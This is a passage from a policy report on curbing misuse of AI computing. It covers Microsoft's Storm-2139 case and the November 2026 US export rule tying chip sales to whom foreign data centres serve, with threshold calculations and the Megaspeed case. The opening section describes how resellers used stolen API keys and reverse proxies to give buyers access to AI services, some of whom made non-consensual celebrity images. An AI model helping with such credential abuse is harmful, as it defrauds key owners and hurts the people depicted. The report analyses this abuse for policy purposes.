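Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network of people who resold access to AI services, including Microsoft's. They obtained customers' stolen credentials from public sources, according to Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation*. These included API keys, the codes a program presents when it uses a paid service. Malpedia's *Storm-2139* says the group used reverse proxies, servers that pass requests between a user and a service. This let buyers use the AI services without their own accounts. Some buyers produced sexual images of celebrities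 without their consent.

Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against ten unidentified people in December 2024. Microsoft later amended the complaint to name four developers living in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. The complaint alleges that one of them controlled a website, software repositories and stolen keys used in the scheme. Microsoft also had a repository on the code-sharing site GitHub taken down, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes*.

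No outsider seems to have blocked or listed Microsoft over this, and Microsoft did not need outside pressure. It gained nothing from the resellers' income, and the abuse harmed its customers and its reputation, so *A* in the model was zero or less. Stricter identity checks would not have helped much, because the stolen keys belonged to genuine customers.

The case fits Heim and Egan's argument about rented access, since a willing provider can cancel a stolen key immediately. Unlike someone running inference privately, the resellers also needed a server that their buyers could reach, so a host or network could have interrupted the business by cutting off the proxy. But the resellers could then set up another proxy and find another key, and a US judgment will be hard to enforce against the defendant in Iran.

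## November 2026: chip supply made to depend on whom a data centre serves

A blocklist does little harm to a company that rents out AI chips, but the company needs new chips every few years, and few firms make the most advanced ones. American export law still applies to those chips when they are abroad. In November 2026 the United States began using that law to control which customers foreign data centres serve.

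The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", a rule aimed mainly at China, on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment, and comments close on 19 January 2027. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026; "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), the agency says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid its limits on chip shipments.

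### Renting a chip used not to count as exporting it

Export controls traditionally apply to things that cross a border, but a chip rented by a customer abroad stays where it is. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its rules because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The law firm WilmerHale quotes this advice in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026).

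The advice became important once the United States restricted chip sales to China. BIS issued a rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in October 2023. Since it took effect that November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country if the chips are "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia and Iran. Companies with such a headquarters or parent are called covered companies below.

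A Chinese company therefore could not buy the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, but it could apparently rent them from another company's data centre there. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. Some of the chips were probably smuggled on to China, but renting them out seemed to be a lawful way to serve the same customers.

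President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 addressed the problem by focusing on the finished model. A cloud provider was supposed to ask whether a customer intended to take its model abroad, and could in some cases be liable for aiding an export violation, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. This left exporters unsure what still applied, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). A year later BIS issued *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), confirming that foreign subsidiaries of covered companies still could not receive the chips without a licence.

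In January 2026 BIS issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which set the terms on which it would consider licences to sell certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, BIS would look at how the buyer screened its own customers to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. A laboratory in the United States also had to test samples, and total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of those to American customers.

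Li (2026) reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access, China's overseas compute plans* that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act that month by an overwhelming majority. The bill would extend export controls to the use of chips through the cloud. It has not become law, so in November BIS acted without it.

### What section 744.24 requires

The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. Sellers need a licence to supply advanced AI chips, servers containing them, or related software and technology if they know that a foreign data centre will use the items and that it gives covered companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Anyone who passes the items on needs a licence under the same conditions. BIS decides on each licence individually, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

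Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of a group of chips.

BIS appears to add up the capacity available to all covered companies at a data centre. Ten Chinese firms renting 76 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, although none comes close to it alone. BIS also adds up capacity across "linked data centres", separate sites that work as a single pool. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that a digital connection is enough to link sites, so splitting a cluster between two buildings does not reduce the capacity counted.

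Knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable. If a data centre in Japan orders 2,000 H100s, the seller has to do the following.

1. It obtains the results of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.
2. It works out how much capacity covered companies have or will have there, including through intermediaries.
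3. If the total is above 12 million TPP, it applies for a licence.
4. If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller has to resolve the doubt before it delivers anything.
5. If it sells without a licence, it tells the data centre that a later change to a restricted use will need permission from BIS.

The fourth step is unusual among the methods in this reference because it gives the seller a good reason to ask questions and to refuse customers that won't answer. Under section 744.24, a data centre's silence about whom it serves creates a legal risk for the seller. MaxiDed's upstream hosts, by contrast, were safer the less they asked, because they could say that they had no idea who was using their servers.

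The rule also applies after delivery. If the Japanese data centre begins to serve covered companies above the threshold a year later, BIS treats this as a "transfer" of the chips, even though they have not moved and have the same owner. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that this can affect chips installed before the rule. According to WilmerHale, the duty applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it, and there is no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.

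Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule does not define "significant", but BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold.

Some of the required checks concern companies even further removed from the seller. A Singaporean company might rent chips in Japan to train a model for a Chinese client, or supply the client with a finished model. According to Holland & Knight, BIS would count either as access "for" the Chinese company. The chip seller would then need to know about a client that even its own customer, the data centre, may never have heard of.

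### What 12 million TPP can do

The National Law Review converts the threshold into numbers of chips.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The Biden rule would have let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice as much.

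The new threshold is low for training. If 758 H100s run at 40% of their full speed for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, they perform

758 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

At that rate, these chips would need about ten and a half years to complete the 10²⁶-operation training run described in the previous section, because they amount to only 1.6% of the 48,000 H100s that Heim and Egan allowed for it.

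A covered company could rent 757 H100s at each of 13 data centres and have enough chips to finish the same run in about ten months. But the sites would have to exchange data constantly to train one model, so BIS would probably treat them as linked. The company could avoid this by training separate, smaller models, but those would be less valuable.

Unless BIS lowers the threshold, it will allow the training of more capable models as training methods improve. After two years of progress at the rate Seferis and Fist cite, 14 months of training on the 758 chips could produce the equivalent of a 10²⁶ model.

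For inference the threshold is already generous. The following estimate rests on three assumptions:

- The model uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time.
- Each of those parameters takes two operations per token, or 8 × 10¹⁰ operations in all.
- The chips run at 10% of full speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

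The output is then

758 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.1 ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 940,000 tokens a second

or about 81 billion tokens a day. At 200 tokens each, that would be 400 million fraudulent emails. The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, but even a tenth of that output would be enough for a very large fraud. A gang that needs only the single eight-chip server described in the previous section would use about 1% of the threshold.

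BIS was mainly concerned with training. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's aim of making it harder for companies from countries of concern "to train advanced SI models". Ignoring a single server makes sense for that purpose, but it means the rule offers little protection against people who misuse finished models.

### How the United States can press a foreign provider

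A data centre in Malaysia may have no American owner, bank account or staff. BIS can still put pressure on it in several ways.

A provider's next order of chips matters most. A seller that needs a licence and doesn't have one must refuse the order. BIS can also tell individual companies in writing that they need a licence to send particular items to a particular customer. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that operators that miss the 90-day deadline face future export restrictions. BIS could, for instance, put them on the Entity List, and sellers would then need a licence to supply them with American technology.

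The earlier model can include this kind of pressure. Let *F* be the revenue a provider expects from chips it has yet to buy, and *s* the chance that keeping an abusive customer will cost it those chips. It turns the customer away when

*s* × *F* > *A* + *C*

where *A* is the customer's payments and *C* the cost of controls. Take the previous section's customer who pays $350m for a training run, and again set *C* at zero. If the provider expects $2bn from its next chips, it should refuse the customer once *s* passes 17.5%, even if no network would ever block it. For a company that has all the chips it wants, *F* is close to zero and the pressure is weak, because the installed chips keep working.

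BIS can also put pressure on the provider's government. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of how the data centre's customers use them, because BIS considers diversion more likely there. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it sent, how much and to whom. According to Holland & Knight, the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies.

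When BIS reviews a licence for one of the five countries, it considers how well the country controls exports and cooperates with American enforcement. A Malaysian data centre that vets its customers carefully could therefore lose a chip order because its government enforces export controls poorly. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five. The rule also states that Commerce will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond by restricting imports from those countries or adding to the Entity List.

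In early November, before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use. The import figures would show how many chips a site should have, and the power figures would show whether it is running them. Assuming each H100 uses 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 758 of them use about one megawatt. Inspectors might visit a site that has imported 10,000 H100s but uses only enough electricity for 4,000. Neither figure shows who the customers are, so the disclosures could help to find smuggled chips but would not reveal a breach of section 744.24.

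### Nvidia's limit and the Megaspeed case

Nvidia had also set its own condition in early November, telling data centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. The article says it is unclear how well this works.

Nvidia's limit and section 744.24 would restrict different data centres. If "business" means computing capacity, a site with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers under Nvidia's limit, but only 757 without a licence under section 744.24. A site with 1,000 H100s that rented 600 to Chinese customers would exceed Nvidia's limit but comply with section 744.24, since 600 H100s have a TPP of 9.5 million. Nvidia's figure may come from the 2023 rule, which BIS now interprets as containing a similar test, set at 50%.

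A chip seller has a conflict of interest as an enforcer because it earns money from every sale, and the sums can be large. Johnson mentions reports that Nvidia made deals worth $12bn with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. The US authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the government's account of the case. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected the company with the Singapore police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore has confirmed that it looked into possible false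 declarations about servers shipped through its territory to Malaysia. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of the government's request for records. A supplier can evidently act quickly, though in this case it seems to have taken an official inquiry. In November 2026 the Associated Press still described Megaspeed as serving Chinese customers. If that is right, Megaspeed was still in that business 17 months after Nvidia began refusing it new chips.

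The government was also slow to use its own powers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a quarrel with China, and said he understood both sides. A government may leave a provider alone for reasons unrelated to the provider's conduct, such as a trade truce, which a blocklist publisher does not have to consider.

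### Does BIS have the authority?

In its press release, BIS describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale read this as a sign that the government was divided over issuing the rule. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), saying it closed a loophole China had used for years.

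It is less certain that BIS has the authority to close that loophole by itself. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale sees the rule as an attempt to also regulate a service that foreigners provide outside the United States. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the bill, told Congress that existing controls did not apply to remote access.

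BIS can answer that section 744.24 requires a licence for supplying chips that somebody will use in a particular way, not for supplying computing power, and that export rules have long restricted how buyers may use what they receive. This answer is fairly convincing for a new chip sale but weaker when a data centre that already owns its chips takes on a new tenant, because the tenant receives only computing power.

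The older rule has caused more alarm among exporters. BIS now says the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 rule has always covered chips bought on a covered company's behalf, including when that company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with over 50% of a data centre's computing. On this reading, some companies have been breaking the law for three years, and BIS advises them to report themselves.

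The National Law Review mocks this as a retroactive ban. The 2023 text did not say that renting counted, and BIS's published advice on cloud computing suggested that it didn't. BIS's reading has some basis, since a data centre that buys chips to rent most of them to one Chinese company is arguably buying them for that company. But an operator with a mixture of tenants would have had trouble guessing that the threshold was 50%. BIS could enforce the new section with much less argument if it did not pursue the old cases.

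### Data centres inside the United States

Section 744.24 applies only to chips that leave the United States. Suppose an American cloud provider has one site in Virginia and another in Japan, and a Chinese company wants to rent 1,000 H100s. Under this rule, the provider needs a licence if it uses the site in Japan but not if it uses the one in Virginia. The identity checks that Commerce proposed for American cloud providers in 2024 would have covered the Virginia site, but they appear never to have taken effect.

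The gap may be less harmful than it seems because, as Heim and Egan argued, rented chips stay under the provider's control. If the rule moves some of those rentals from Malaysia to Virginia, American authorities will be able to order the provider to act, though the provider would still need to know who its customer was.

### Headquarters instead of conduct

Whether a data centre needs a licence depends on who its customers are and how much computing they can use. It must apply for one if a Chinese carmaker uses 1,000 H100s to simulate crashes, but not if a fraud gang uses the same number of chips through a front company in Cyprus, as long as nobody in a covered country owns or controls that company.

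One exception depends on use. A data centre may provide any amount of computing to covered companies exclusively for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, if the exporter reports this to BIS. Software that writes product descriptions would not qualify, because the definition excludes systems that generate new content. BIS may also ask what a customer is doing when deciding whether to grant a licence.

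A company's headquarters is much easier to check than its conduct, because the seller can ask for ownership records and nobody has to inspect a customer's code or decide whether a complaint is justified. Front companies can still evade the checks, as they evaded sanctions on hosts, but the rule tests for control as well as ownership, which should catch some of them.

The rule's drawback is that it hardly distinguishes providers that act on abuse reports from those that ignore them. A data centre with enough Chinese customers will need a licence even if it answers every report within an hour, while one with no Chinese customers can discard its reports and still buy chips freely, at least outside the countries where BIS requires a licence for every shipment.

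### Could chip supply enforce abuse controls?

The United States could in principle make chip sales depend on how a provider deals with misuse. Heim and colleagues had a similar idea for frontier developers, and the H200 rule already made a buyer's customer checks part of the licence decision.

Withholding new chips from a provider would harm innocent customers much less than blocking or disconnecting it, because the machines they already use would keep running. The provider could also regain its supply by improving its conduct, whereas sanctions that freeze a host's assets give it little to gain from behaving better.

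Congress would probably have to pass a law to give this a firmer legal basis. Export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy, and BIS's power over remote access is doubtful even for Chinese AI companies. Restricting a provider's chip supply because it responds slowly to phishing reports would be harder to justify on those grounds.

BIS would also need a standard that an outsider can check. The standard might require a provider to answer each documented complaint within two days, close the accounts of repeat offenders and keep records of both. The chip seller would struggle to judge whether a provider does this, since it rarely hears from the victims. An independent auditor could instead examine a sample of complaints and issue a certificate. The seller would then only have to ask for the certificate. BIS could keep the presumption from section 744.24, so that a provider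 that refused an audit would count as having failed it.

The threshold would also have to work differently, because Section 744.24 counts the chips that covered companies can use, and a gang with eight chips would fall far below 12 million TPP. A rule on abuse controls could instead apply to any provider that buys more than a certain number of chips, and require it to handle complaints about all its customers, however small.

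Even then, the rule would miss most of the abuse described in this report. Phishing sites and botnet controllers run on ordinary servers, whose processors anyone can buy second-hand. Resellers like MaxiDed buy no hardware, though their upstream hosts may. Providers of AI computing could turn to smuggled or older chips, or in time to Chinese ones, since China is building its own chip industry.

The very large clouds would be the hardest case. They buy so many chips that *F* is high and the pressure on them could be strong. But they are also the chip makers' best customers, and a government that hesitated to restrict one company in Singapore would find it far harder to stop deliveries to one of its own largest companies over a backlog of abuse reports. A credible penalty for them would probably have to be smaller, such as a fine or a delayed shipment.
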